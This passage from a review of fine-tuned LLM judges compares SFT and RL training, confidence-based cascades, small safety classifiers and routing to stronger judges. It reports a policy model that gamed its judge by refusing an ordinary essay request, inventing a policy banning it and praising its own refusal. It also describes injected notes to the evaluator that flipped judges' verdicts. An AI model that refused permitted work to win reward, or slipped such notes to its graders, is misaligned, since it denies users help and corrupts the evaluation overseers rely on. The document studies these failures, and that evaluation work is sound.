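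A comparison with a general model of the same size gives better evidence that these judges are narrow. Skywork-Critic was six points ahead of Llama-3.3-70B on RewardBench, three ahead on JudgeBench, one ahead on RM-Bench and one behind on PPE. Self-Taught-Eval-70B was also six points ahead on RewardBench, but at most about one point ahead elsewhere. These results are consistent with training that suited RewardBench particularly well, although Llama-3.3-70B may not be the model either judge started from.

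Prompted judges can also perform unevenly across domains. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small prompted judges and found that the gap between their scores on mathematics and general questions ranged from under 10 points to nearly 40, depending on the model family. Qwen 2.5 scored above 90% on mathematics but below 65% on general questions. A judge fine-tuned from such a model could inherit the gap even if fine-tuning didn't make it more specialised.

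JudgePanel shows that judge training can carry over to new questions and answers. Qian and colleagues had several models judge pairs of chatbot answers and discuss their disagreements, then kept about 8,500 discussions that reached the human verdict. They trained Qwen3-14B to write such discussions, first by SFT and then by RL. None of the training questions or answers appeared in the four benchmarks. The trained judge scored 5 points higher than its base model on RewardBench and 15 points higher on RM-Bench, and a 32B version gained 4 and 15 points. The paper doesn't give the base models' scores on the other two benchmarks.

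Further training on 200 to 500 examples from data related to each benchmark added another 1.1 to 3.5 points. Like RefreshAdvantage, this gain shows that some mismatch with the new material remained and that a small amount of matching data reduced it. The paper doesn't report whether a judge adapted to one benchmark lost accuracy on the others.

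## Why does training narrow some judges and not others?

SFT made the image judge much worse than its base model on pairs of images, whereas RL helped RewardAnything apply new principles better than its base model could. In the same-base controls from 2024 to 2026, training usually did not make a judge worse than its base model.

### Trained judges against their own base models

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) ran some early controls of this kind in *JudgeBench*. Their benchmark has 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to hard questions, with one right and one wrong answer in each pair. The scores are consistent accuracy, except that a right verdict in one order and a tie in the other also count as correct.

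Most fine-tuned judges did badly, with PandaLM scoring 13.1%, JudgeLM-7B 25.1% and Auto-J 36.6%. Tan and colleagues say these scores are below a random baseline of 50%, but the random baseline for consistent accuracy is 25%. PandaLM and JudgeLM also had a 2,048-token limit, so the researchers had to cut off the beginnings of long answers.

For three judges, the paper also has scores for the base model.

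| Judge | Base model | Judge's score | Base model's score, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4 | 40.9 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Llama-3.1-70B | 57.4 | 52.3 |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | Mistral-7B | 34.9 | 7.4 |

(The paper's own comparison gives Prometheus 2 a score of 38.3, which seems to be its result on the knowledge questions alone.)

All three judges beat their base models, but the 27-point gain for Prometheus 2 is little evidence of better judgment. Its base model, Mistral-7B, picked the first answer in 624 of 700 runs with one prompt and called a tie in 618 with another, so training mainly got the model to choose between the answers.

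In a broader control from 2025, Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 with RL on 22,000 synthetic pairs from chatbot questions and competition mathematics. The table compares J1 with its base models and with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs with two rounds of DPO. It reports consistent accuracy for JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, which tests whether answers meet the constraints in an instruction, and ordinary accuracy for the other benchmarks.

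| Test | 8B base | 8B, DPO | 8B, RL | 70B base | 70B, DPO | 70B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | 56.4 | 55.5 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
| PPE, correctness | 54.7 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 68.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
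| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

J1 beat its base model on every test at both sizes. The 8B EvalPlanner gained about 14 points on RewardBench and RM-Bench but fell below its base model on three other tests. That looks like mild narrowing, though the drops are only one to two points.

The size of such gains depends heavily on how the base model is prompted. Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.3% on JudgeBench with Whitehouse and colleagues' prompt but 40.9% in Tan and colleagues' test, where it was prompted to answer the question itself first and received some credit for ties. The 8B J1 scored 42.0%, which is hardly an improvement on the higher figure. When the base model scored each answer separately, it reached 46.3%, and a version of J1 trained to judge that way reached 57.7%. This 11-point gain is more convincing because both models judged in the same format.

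The consistent accuracy of J1's pairwise 8B judge on JudgeBench rose by almost ten points over its base model, mostly because its verdict changed less often when the order of the responses changed. Its accuracy averaged over the two orders rose only from 54.9% to 57.3%.

### Too little variety

Huang and colleagues blamed narrowing on training with a single task and template, so training on many tasks should help to prevent it.

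*Foundational Autoraters* (2024) describes FLAMe, a family of judges trained on more than 100 assessment tasks and over five million human judgments. FLAMe generalised much better to tasks left out of its training, and beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 on many of them. It also outperformed all the proprietary prompted judges in the comparison on 8 of 12 benchmarks. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning doesn't inherently produce a task-specific classifier. But FLAMe also had human labels and far more data than the early judges, so its success can't be credited to task variety alone.

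The clearest evidence that varied training data helps is a small experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which mixing examples with and without reference answers removed most of JudgeLM's format bias. Variety isn't always enough, however. RewardAnything's training data had 150 principles, and the SFT version still performed worse than its base model.

A judge also doesn't need highly varied training data to handle new questions. J1 trained on pairs from only two collections of questions, and it improved on all six tests. But those tests mostly changed the questions and answers, so J1 might still depend on its template or its usual standard of quality.

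### Forgetting how to follow instructions

A judge's training targets all have much the same layout. SFT makes that layout more probable, and if no training example requires a different one, the model may produce it even when the prompt specifies something else. For example, JudgeLM and PandaLM skipped the reasoning that Huang and colleagues had asked for.

One way to keep a judge general is to mix ordinary instructions and answers into its training data. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge built on Gemma-2-27B that writes its own criteria for each question before scoring the answers. After supervised training on both judgments and general instructions, it averaged 68.8 over four judging benchmarks, compared with 66.1 without the judgments and 63.3 without the general instructions.

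If the 63.3 version still trained on the judgments, ordinary instructions contributed more to judging than examples of judging did. This fits the idea that the judge would forget how to follow instructions without them, but the benchmarks don't measure forgetting directly. A better test would be to give the judge and its base model instructions unrelated to judging and compare how often each follows them.

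### Labels without reasoning

A judge trained only on labels must reach its verdict in one step, which may favour cues that are quick to detect. If the judge writes its reasoning first, it can base the verdict on that reasoning, such as a check of each answer against the criterion.

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on JudgeLM's 100,000 examples by SFT and by RL, then tested them on PandaLM's human-labeled questions. The table shows the judges' agreement with the human labels.

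| Judge | JudgeLM's test (same source as the training data) | PandaLM's test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SFT | 83.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, RL | 83.7 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 76.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 82.0 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | 83.7 | 78.3 |

SFT improved both models on the outside test, and RL improved them more. The two methods were nearly level on the in-domain test. (Ties inflate the gains somewhat. Without them, the 7B RL judge's lead over its base model shrinks from 14 points to nine.)

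RL may not explain the whole difference, because the RL judge also reasoned before scoring, whereas the SFT judge seems to have given its scores first and explained them afterwards. In one example, the task was to write study notes on US history. The first answer repeated the same vague sentences, and the second listed dated events. The SFT judge gave both a 5, then wrote that "the response was repetitive" without specifying which one. The RL judge identified the first answer's repetition and wrong founding date, and gave the answers 2 and 9.

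A breakdown by topic suggests that the reasoning mattered. Chen and colleagues had a model rate how much reasoning each item took to judge. The RL judge had no lead over the SFT judge in office software, where about 7% of items needed reasoning, but it led by 4.5 F1 points in entertainment and media, where 29% did. There are only five topics, but the lead grew with each increase in the share of items that needed reasoning.

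A model can get much of a trained judge's gain from general reasoning ability, without judge training. Whitehouse and colleagues tested Llama models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. On RM-Bench, the 8B version scored 69.3%, compared with 54.0% for ordinary Llama and 73.4% for J1. On JudgeBench, however, it did slightly worse than ordinary Llama, and J1 did ten points better.

Bare labels don't always make a worse judge. On JudgeBench, a Skywork reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B, which outputs only a score, was right on 62.3% of pairs. Skywork's 8B text judge scored 53.4%, but it had to be right in both orders. It was inconsistent on 18.9% of pairs, and it gave no ties or invalid verdicts, so its average accuracy in a single order was

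$$53.4 + \frac{18.9}{2} \approx 62.9\%,$$

about the same as the reward model's.

DeepSeek's experiments show a trade-off. Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained a reward model that outputs only scores, using the same base model and, as far as possible, the same data as DeepSeek-GRM. The score-only model got 66.7% on PPE's correctness questions, against 59.8% for DeepSeek-GRM, but only 57.9% on the RMB benchmark, against 69.0%. Their averages over four benchmarks were within about a point of each other. A builder who ran only PPE correctness or only RMB could have concluded that either model was clearly better, depending on the test.

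### Learning from another model's judgments

Imitating a teacher's text in SFT can require large changes to the judge's weights, because that text may be very unlike what the judge would write. RL trains the judge on its own text instead.

J1, JudgeLRM, RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM all use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each training input, the judge samples a group of judgments, each with reasoning and a verdict. A simple rule assigns each judgment a reward $R_i$, for example 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then computes

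$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation. An update makes the tokens of judgments with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those of the others less probable.

Suppose two of eight judgments are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right judgment gets $A = 1.73$ and each wrong one gets $A = -0.58$. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the judge learns nothing from that input. RL therefore works only on inputs that the judge already sometimes gets right.

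There is some evidence that models can judge before anyone trains them to. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) found that a 4B base model, shown a few examples, beat random guessing at predicting the scores GPT-5.4 would give the model's answers. Training on just 160 examples improved the predictions. Beating random guessing is a low bar, though, because always predicting a typical score would also do it.

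RL does not remove the problem of a constant criterion, because the reward depends only on the verdict. A judge that reaches the right verdict by a shortcut gets the same reward as one that applies the criterion.

Xu and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of training methods. They started with CompassJudger-7B, already a trained judge, and trained it further on about 10,000 pairs of answers to logic and mathematics problems. The SFT and DPO versions used judgments written by Llama-3.1-70B. The table gives consistent accuracy on JudgeBench and on ReasoningJudgeBench, a larger test that they built.

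| Further training | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 37.7 |
| SFT on the teacher's judgments | 42.9 | 33.0 |
| DPO on the teacher's judgments | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Standard RL | 52.0 | 41.3 |
| RL that compares judgments across both answer orders | 56.9 | 45.0 |

All versions of the judge wrote a critique before the verdict, so written reasoning can't explain the difference. SFT made the judge worse on both tests, even though the training pairs were meant to improve this kind of judging.

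Xu and colleagues suggest two causes: the teacher's text was unlike the judge's own, and the teacher's ability limited the judge's. That limit may have been low, since Llama-3.1-70B scored 52.3% on JudgeBench in Tan and colleagues' tests, only three points above CompassJudger's starting score here. SFT can do much more with a better teacher. Singh and colleagues' SFT judges learned from GPT-4o, and all of them beat their base models on new mathematics questions.

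The results for DeepSeek-GRM help separate the effect of training a judge on its own text from the effect of RL. In the supervised stage, the model sampled its own judgments, and Liu, Wang and colleagues kept only those that matched the known labels. They also dropped inputs that the model always got right. The starting version averaged 66.1. The supervised stage alone raised the average to 68.8, RL alone raised it to 68.7, and the two together raised it to 69.9.

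SFT on the model's own correct judgments therefore helped as much as RL did. This suggests that the source of the judgments matters more than the choice between SFT and RL, at least on these benchmarks. But sampling eight judgments and combining their scores raised the judge's average by 2.7 points with RL and by only 1.5 without.

### RL can narrow a judge too

The idea that SFT memorises while RL generalises would explain the image judge and RewardAnything, but RL-trained judges have also lost abilities.

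Xu and colleagues tested their best RL judge on tasks other than reasoning. Its score fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on HHH, a test of helpfulness and safety, and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long answers to open questions, but rose by almost three points on summaries. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained the same way, improved on all three tests, including by 12 points on long answers. The same training can therefore narrow a strong judge while broadening a weak model, which has less general ability to lose.

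JudgeLRM-7B also started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but it scored below that model in Xu and colleagues' tests, probably in part because its output was badly formatted. Their own judge, built on the same model, scored ten points above it. Both judges were trained with GRPO, but JudgeLRM was trained on ordinary chatbot answers, while theirs was trained on reasoning problems like some of those in the tests.

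Training can affect the same judge differently across topics. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how inconsistent judges' verdicts were. Overall, the 3B and 7B versions of JudgeLRM were 3% and 14% less inconsistent than their respective base models. The 3B version was much less inconsistent than its base model on mathematics and safety, but more inconsistent on factuality and on whether answers stayed focused.

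*RM-R1* (2025) trains models to imitate stronger models' reasoning before applying RL, because weaker models trained with RL alone often failed to produce good rubrics and convincing reasoning for chat questions. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the 32B version of RM-R1 beat GPT-4o by 15 points on the mathematics part of ReasoningJudgeBench but trailed it by 11 points on questions from specialised fields. A comparison with GPT-4o can't show whether training caused this unevenness.

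### Reasoning judges as a training signal

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 judges by training other models on their scores. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold standard. It labelled the judges' training data and later scored the models trained with those judges.

The table compares three kinds of judge. One learned bare scores by SFT, one learned to reason by RL alone, and one first learned to imitate the gold standard's reasoning and was then trained with RL. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold standard on in-domain examples, where 100 is perfect, and what happened to the models trained using each judge.

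| Judge | In-domain agreement | Gold standard's scores for models trained on its rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Bare scores, 14B | 87.8 | Fell by the end of training |
| RL alone, 8B | 86.0 | Stayed low |
| Imitation, then RL, 4B | 85.9 | Rose to very high levels |

Only the judge with the lowest in-domain agreement produced models that received high scores from the gold standard. Models trained on the other two judges learned to get nearly full marks from their own judge, but the gold standard scored them lower.

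In this experiment, RL without imitation failed and imitating a teacher helped, the reverse of Xu and colleagues' result. One likely reason is that the teacher's verdicts here were also the ones counted as correct, so copying its reasoning was a good way to predict its scores on unfamiliar answers. Xu and colleagues' teacher, by contrast, could be wrong about which solution was correct. The RL stage added little. According to Liu, Yu and colleagues, it mainly reduced badly formatted outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

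Judges that imitated longer reasoning also led to better models. Reasoning averaging 43 tokens led to worse models than reasoning of 200 tokens, and reasoning of almost 1,000 tokens led to the best. Giving a bare-score judge a rubric for each question raised its agreement to 89.7 but did not stop models from exploiting the judge.

However, the high scores went to poor answers. When asked for an essay about personal habits, one trained model refused, invented a policy banning such essays, and added a note praising its refusal. The gold standard rewarded this, and so did GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark, where it preferred the model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The reasoning judge generalised in that it still agreed with its teacher on very unusual answers, but it also inherited the teacher's weakness. The gold standard and GPT-4.1 were both prompted judges,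 so the weakness didn't come from judge training.

### Comparisons that change one thing at a time

Most comparisons of SFT and RL also change something else. The table lists the main ones, with the differences that could explain the result.

| Comparison | Better outside the training data | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Image judge, SFT or RL | RL | Only the RL judge reasoned first |
| JudgeLRM, SFT or RL | RL | Only the RL judge reasoned first |
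| CompassJudger, SFT or RL | RL on reasoning tests | The SFT judgments came from a teacher |
| EvalPlanner (DPO) or J1 (RL) | RL, mostly at 8B | Prompts and training settings, but both judges reasoned |
| DeepSeek-GRM, SFT on its own judgments or RL | About equal | The SFT data left out inputs that were too easy |
| Qwen3 judges, RL with or without imitation first | With imitation | The first judge had an extra stage of training |
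| Qwen3 judges, short or long reasoning | Long | The number of training examples, slightly |

When the SFT judge reasons and learns from its own judgments, as in DeepSeek-GRM, most of RL's advantage disappears. That is only one experiment, and none of its four benchmarks tests a reversed criterion. A more decisive study would train one base model on the same pairs in four ways: SFT on bare labels, SFT on a teacher's reasoning, SFT on the model's own correct reasoning, and RL. It would then compare each judge with the base model in a new format and under a reversed criterion.

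## When is a narrow judge good enough?

A narrow judge is good enough as long as the task doesn't change. A company that screens every chatbot reply against one fixed safety policy, or marks exam answers against a key, needs a judge that is accurate on that task and gains nothing from one that can also apply other criteria. Such judges can take little compute and data to train. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a version of their encoder on 100,000 labelled examples in about two GPU-hours, and it marked multiple-choice and mathematics answers just as well as the version trained on a million.

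### Small safety classifiers against larger judges

Safety screening is harder than marking against a key because people disagree about what counts as harmful. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained two small encoders to label a chatbot's answer as harmful or safe. They built the training data, 563,216 question-answer pairs, by running 9,968 prompts through 16 chatbots with several attack techniques. Seven larger judges voted on each pair, and the majority verdict became the label.

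They then tested the encoders and the seven judges on 42,899 new answers from four recent models. Five of the judges were general models with a safety prompt, and two were versions of Llama Guard.

| Judge | F1 | Harmful answers missed | Flagged answers that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.767 | 20.8% | 74.3% |
| SorryBench prompt, GPT-4o-mini | 0.706 | 11.2% | 58.5% |
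| JailbreakBench prompt, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.615 | 49.3% | 78.1% |
| Encoder, 150M | 0.547 | 42.2% | 51.9% |
| Encoder, 400M | 0.449 | 14.6% | 30.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.385 | 65.8% | 44.0% |
| Simple safety prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.319 | 0.6% | 19.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.309 | 55.3% | 23.6% |
| StrongReject prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.289 | 10.0% | 17.2% |

Both encoders had a higher F1 than four of the larger judges and a lower F1 than the other three. They were also much faster. The smaller encoder processed up to 245 conversations a second, compared with 1.3 for Llama Guard 4 on the same hardware.

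F1 may not be the right measure for a given user, though. Claude Haiku with the simple prompt missed almost nothing but flagged a quarter of all answers, which might suit someone who has staff to review them. The encoders were given only the last question and answer of a conversation. When the attacker had split a request into harmless-looking parts, the 150M encoder missed half of the harmful answers, but the 400M encoder missed only 11.6%.

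The labels limit what the comparison can show, because the seven judges often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa on the training data was 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The two judges that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 barely agreed with each other (0.03), so much of the disagreement came from their prompts, which define harm differently. A narrow judge makes sense when the criterion is fixed, but the encoders learned a blend of seven standards that nobody had written down.

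It is also unclear what the test labels measure. Jeon and colleagues describe them as the benchmarks' own labels for the prompts, not for the answers. But the 400M encoder's results imply that the share of items labelled harmful was

$$\frac{\text{precision} \times \text{share flagged}}{\text{recall}} = \frac{0.304 \times 13.4\%}{0.854} \approx 4.8\%,$$

which seems far too low for prompts designed to elicit harm. On the items labelled harmful, an average of 4.9 of the seven judges voted "harmful", as one might expect if their majority vote had set the labels. If so, the scores show how well each judge matched the panel, which is a weaker result than detecting harm.

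On a subset where the judges mostly agreed, the encoders' F1 rose to between 0.80 and 0.90, depending on the version. Jeon and colleagues conclude that noisy labels were a main limit on performance. But removing disputed answers also removes hard ones, so scores should rise even if the labels were perfect.

One recommendation is to use encoders as a first filter and send the difficult cases to a larger judge. The user then needs a way to recognise those cases.

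### CascadedEval

Huang and colleagues proposed a method for this called CascadedEval. It keeps the fine-tuned judge's verdict when the judge is confident and asks GPT-4 about the rest:

1. The fine-tuned judge, with weights $\theta_j$, reads an input $x$ and writes an output $y$ of $T$ tokens.
2. A script measures how spread out the judge's probabilities were at each token, over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and takes the average. This is the entropy:

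$$SE(y \mid x, \theta_j) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v=1}^{V} p_{\theta_j}(y_t^v)\,\log p_{\theta_j}(y_t^v).$$

3. The base model, with weights $\theta_b$, processes the same input and output, and the script subtracts its entropy:

$$SE\text{-}Cali(y \mid x, \theta_j) = SE(y \mid x, \theta_j) - SE(y \mid x, \theta_b).$$

4. The half of the inputs on which the judge is less confident goes to GPT-4, whose verdict replaces the judge's.

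The paper calls these quantities confidence scores, but a high entropy means low confidence. Subtracting the base model's entropy from the judge's is meant to isolate the confidence that came from judge training. Suppose the output is a single token and the judge gives one verdict a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, an entropy of 0.06. If the base model was split evenly, its entropy was 0.69 and the difference is −0.63, so training made the model much more confident. If the base model was already as confident as the judge, the difference is zero. An easy input on which both models are confident can therefore look less familiar than a harder one on which training raised confidence.

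The table shows accuracy on one safety test and three of the judges' own test sets.

| Judge | SALAD-Bench | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.8 | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 69.7 |
| JudgeLM-7B with CascadedEval | 96.4 | 84.5 | 75.1 | 54.1 | 77.5 |
| Auto-J-13B | 72.8 | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 69.1 |
| Auto-J-13B with CascadedEval | 93.9 | 81.1 | 76.3 | 57.7 | 77.2 |
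| GPT-4 alone | 98.8 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 78.9 |

When a confidence signal selected half of the inputs to send to GPT-4, JudgeLM's average came within 1.4 points of GPT-4's. Sending a random half instead should have raised JudgeLM's average to about 74.3, midway between the two models. The confidence signal therefore accounts for roughly 3.2 of the 7.8 points gained, and the figure for Auto-J is about the same.

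Subtracting the base model's entropy made little difference. Huang and colleagues also measured each judge's accuracy on the half of each test where it was more confident. JudgeLM averaged 79.6% across the four tests when they chose that half using plain entropy and 79.1% when they used the subtraction. Auto-J averaged 73.6% and 74.0%, respectively. A user could probably skip the subtraction and avoid running a second model.

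Huang and colleagues say that their signal measures how well an input matches the judge's training, but it may mostly measure difficulty, since it also separated easier from harder items on JudgeLM's own test, where nothing was out of scope. Each test was split in half separately, so the results don't show whether the signal could detect that a whole test was unfamiliar. The judges date from 2023, as does the GPT-4 model used as the fallback.

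Every method that relies on the judge's own confidence has a more basic limitation, which is that high confidence doesn't show that the judge is applying the requested criterion. A judge that completely ignores the criterion will be just as confident after someone reverses it. Low confidence can still expose unfamiliar questions and answers.

### Measuring distance from the training data

A judge can be unsure because two answers are about equally good, or because they are unlike anything in its training data. A stronger judge is more likely to help in the second case. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built a pairwise reward model that separates the two. It divides its raw preference for one answer by

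$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi},$$

where $\phi$ is a vector of features computed from the model's internal state, $\lambda$ is a scaling factor, and $\Sigma$ is a matrix estimated from the training data. The value of $u$ grows as an input moves away from the training examples, whether or not the two answers are close in quality.

They trained an 8B model on about 6,800 pairs. As intended, $u$ was higher on two outside benchmarks than on data from the same source as the training set. On RM-Bench, the 8B model alone judged 68.0% of pairs correctly. Sending the 44% of pairs with the highest $u$ to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for sending a random 44% and 88.1% for sending every pair. This is good evidence that distance from the training data helps identify which pairs to send to a stronger judge.

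It is also possible to measure distance without using the judge's output. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that monitors a safety classifier in use at the security company Sangfor. A separate model turns each conversation $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$, and the system averages its distance from the ten nearest training examples:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{x' \in \text{NN}_{10}(x)} \big(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x'))\big).$$

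The system keeps a conversation if it scores higher than 99% of the training examples, each scored against the others. It then groups similar conversations, and people review any group of at least 30. This can reveal a new topic, such as requests for help with gambling, that the classifier labels safe with high confidence.

Ming and colleagues still rely on people to find new jailbreak techniques because they consider automatic detection of them unreliable. The system also removes the judging template before it measures distance, so it would not detect a change in the criterion.

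Another option is to train the judge to classify whether an input is within its scope. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) describes a reward model that outputs both a score and a label for whether the input belongs to a category the model handles well. The builder must know those categories in advance.

### Newer ways to decide what to pass on

Even a perfect measure of a small judge's uncertainty would not show whether a larger judge would do better. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small network, or router, to predict when Llama Guard's 1B version would be wrong and its 8B version right. Across six test sets, the router found these cases with an average F1 of 0.50, compared with 0.35 using the small model's entropy. But training a router isn't always worthwhile. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) found that disagreement among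 several cheap program-based judges worked about as well as a fine-tuned router.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of this approach. Jev is a commercial model that outputs a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. The researchers accepted Jev's verdict when its probability reached a threshold and otherwise used GPT-6's. Jev's developer has not published how it was trained, so the results are evidence about routing but only weak evidence about fine-tuning.

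| Test | Jev alone | GPT-6 alone | Both, with routing | Share sent to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.8 | 92.4 | 93.7 | 25% |
| JudgeBench, GPT-4o's answers | 81.3 | 93.0 | 92.2 | 65% |
| PPE, correctness | 78.2 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 68% |
| JudgeBench, Claude's answers | 70.9 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 89% |

The thresholds were set beforehand on separate labelled pairs. Where Jev was weak, routing preserved accuracy by sending most pairs to GPT-6, so it saved little money.

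Routing works less well when the first judge is confidently wrong. We can measure this by the chance that a correct verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 means confidence is useless. For Jev, this chance was 0.84 when both answers had the same style and 0.76 when the wrong answer was more elaborate, but 0.50 on general responses judged without a reference. GPT-5.4 was also close to guessing on those responses, so a stronger judge would not have solved the problem.

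Li, Miao and colleagues also give a rule for choosing the threshold. On each of $n$ labelled items, let $d_i$ be 1 if only the combined system is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. The user picks the threshold that sends the fewest items to GPT-6 while satisfying

$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} \ge -0.02,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of the $d_i$ and $s_d$ their standard deviation. This keeps even a pessimistic estimate of the loss within two points. With about 100 labels, thresholds chosen this way lost more than two points in about 5% of simulated trials. When the rule used only $\bar d$, that happened in 40% to 50% of them.

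The saving from sending only some items to a general-purpose model depends heavily on the task. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) matched Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on LLMBar by sending it 17% of the pairs. On JudgeBench, the system sent it 41% and was still almost three points less accurate. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) sent about 10% of items to a GPT model and gained three points on a multilingual knowledge test, but less on two other tasks.

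### When to validate a judge again

Every new criterion needs a new test, because the change may not show up in the judge's confidence or in how far the conversation is from its training data. The test should include answers that pass under one criterion and fail under the other. Safety classifiers that read a policy from the prompt also need a new test for each new policy, even though they don't need retraining.

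A judge can also lose accuracy when the form of the answers changes. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained one encoder on answers that ended in a fixed phrase and another on free-form answers. On free-form answers to questions about a passage, the encoder trained on fixed-phrase answers scored 84.3% and the other scored 91.6%. On mathematics the gap was less than half a point, so the size of the loss is hard to predict without testing. Judges can also be less accurate on answers from new models, which is another reason to test.

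A judge also needs a new test before it grades text from a user, a model in training, or any other author that could benefit from misleading it. Subramanian changed the wrong answer in each pair by adding a note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed less than 5% of correct verdicts for five judges, but 17% to 49% for nine others, including Jev.

A judge can become much less useful when the proportion of each verdict changes. About 30% of the 400M safety encoder's flags were right when roughly one answer in 20 was labelled harmful. If only one in 100 were harmful and the encoder's error rates stayed the same, about 8% of its flags would be right.

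Sometimes the judge changes. The original judge for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, was a fine-tuned GPT-3 that is no longer available. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) used a prompted Qwen model instead. Scores from the two judges are comparable only if someone has run both on the same answers. The same applies when a vendor updates the stronger judge in a cascade, because the old threshold may no longer suit it.

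A small sample will reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a slight one. With 100 labelled items and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about six points either way. Detecting a drop of two or three points takes well over a thousand items, or a direct comparison of the old and new set-ups on the same items.
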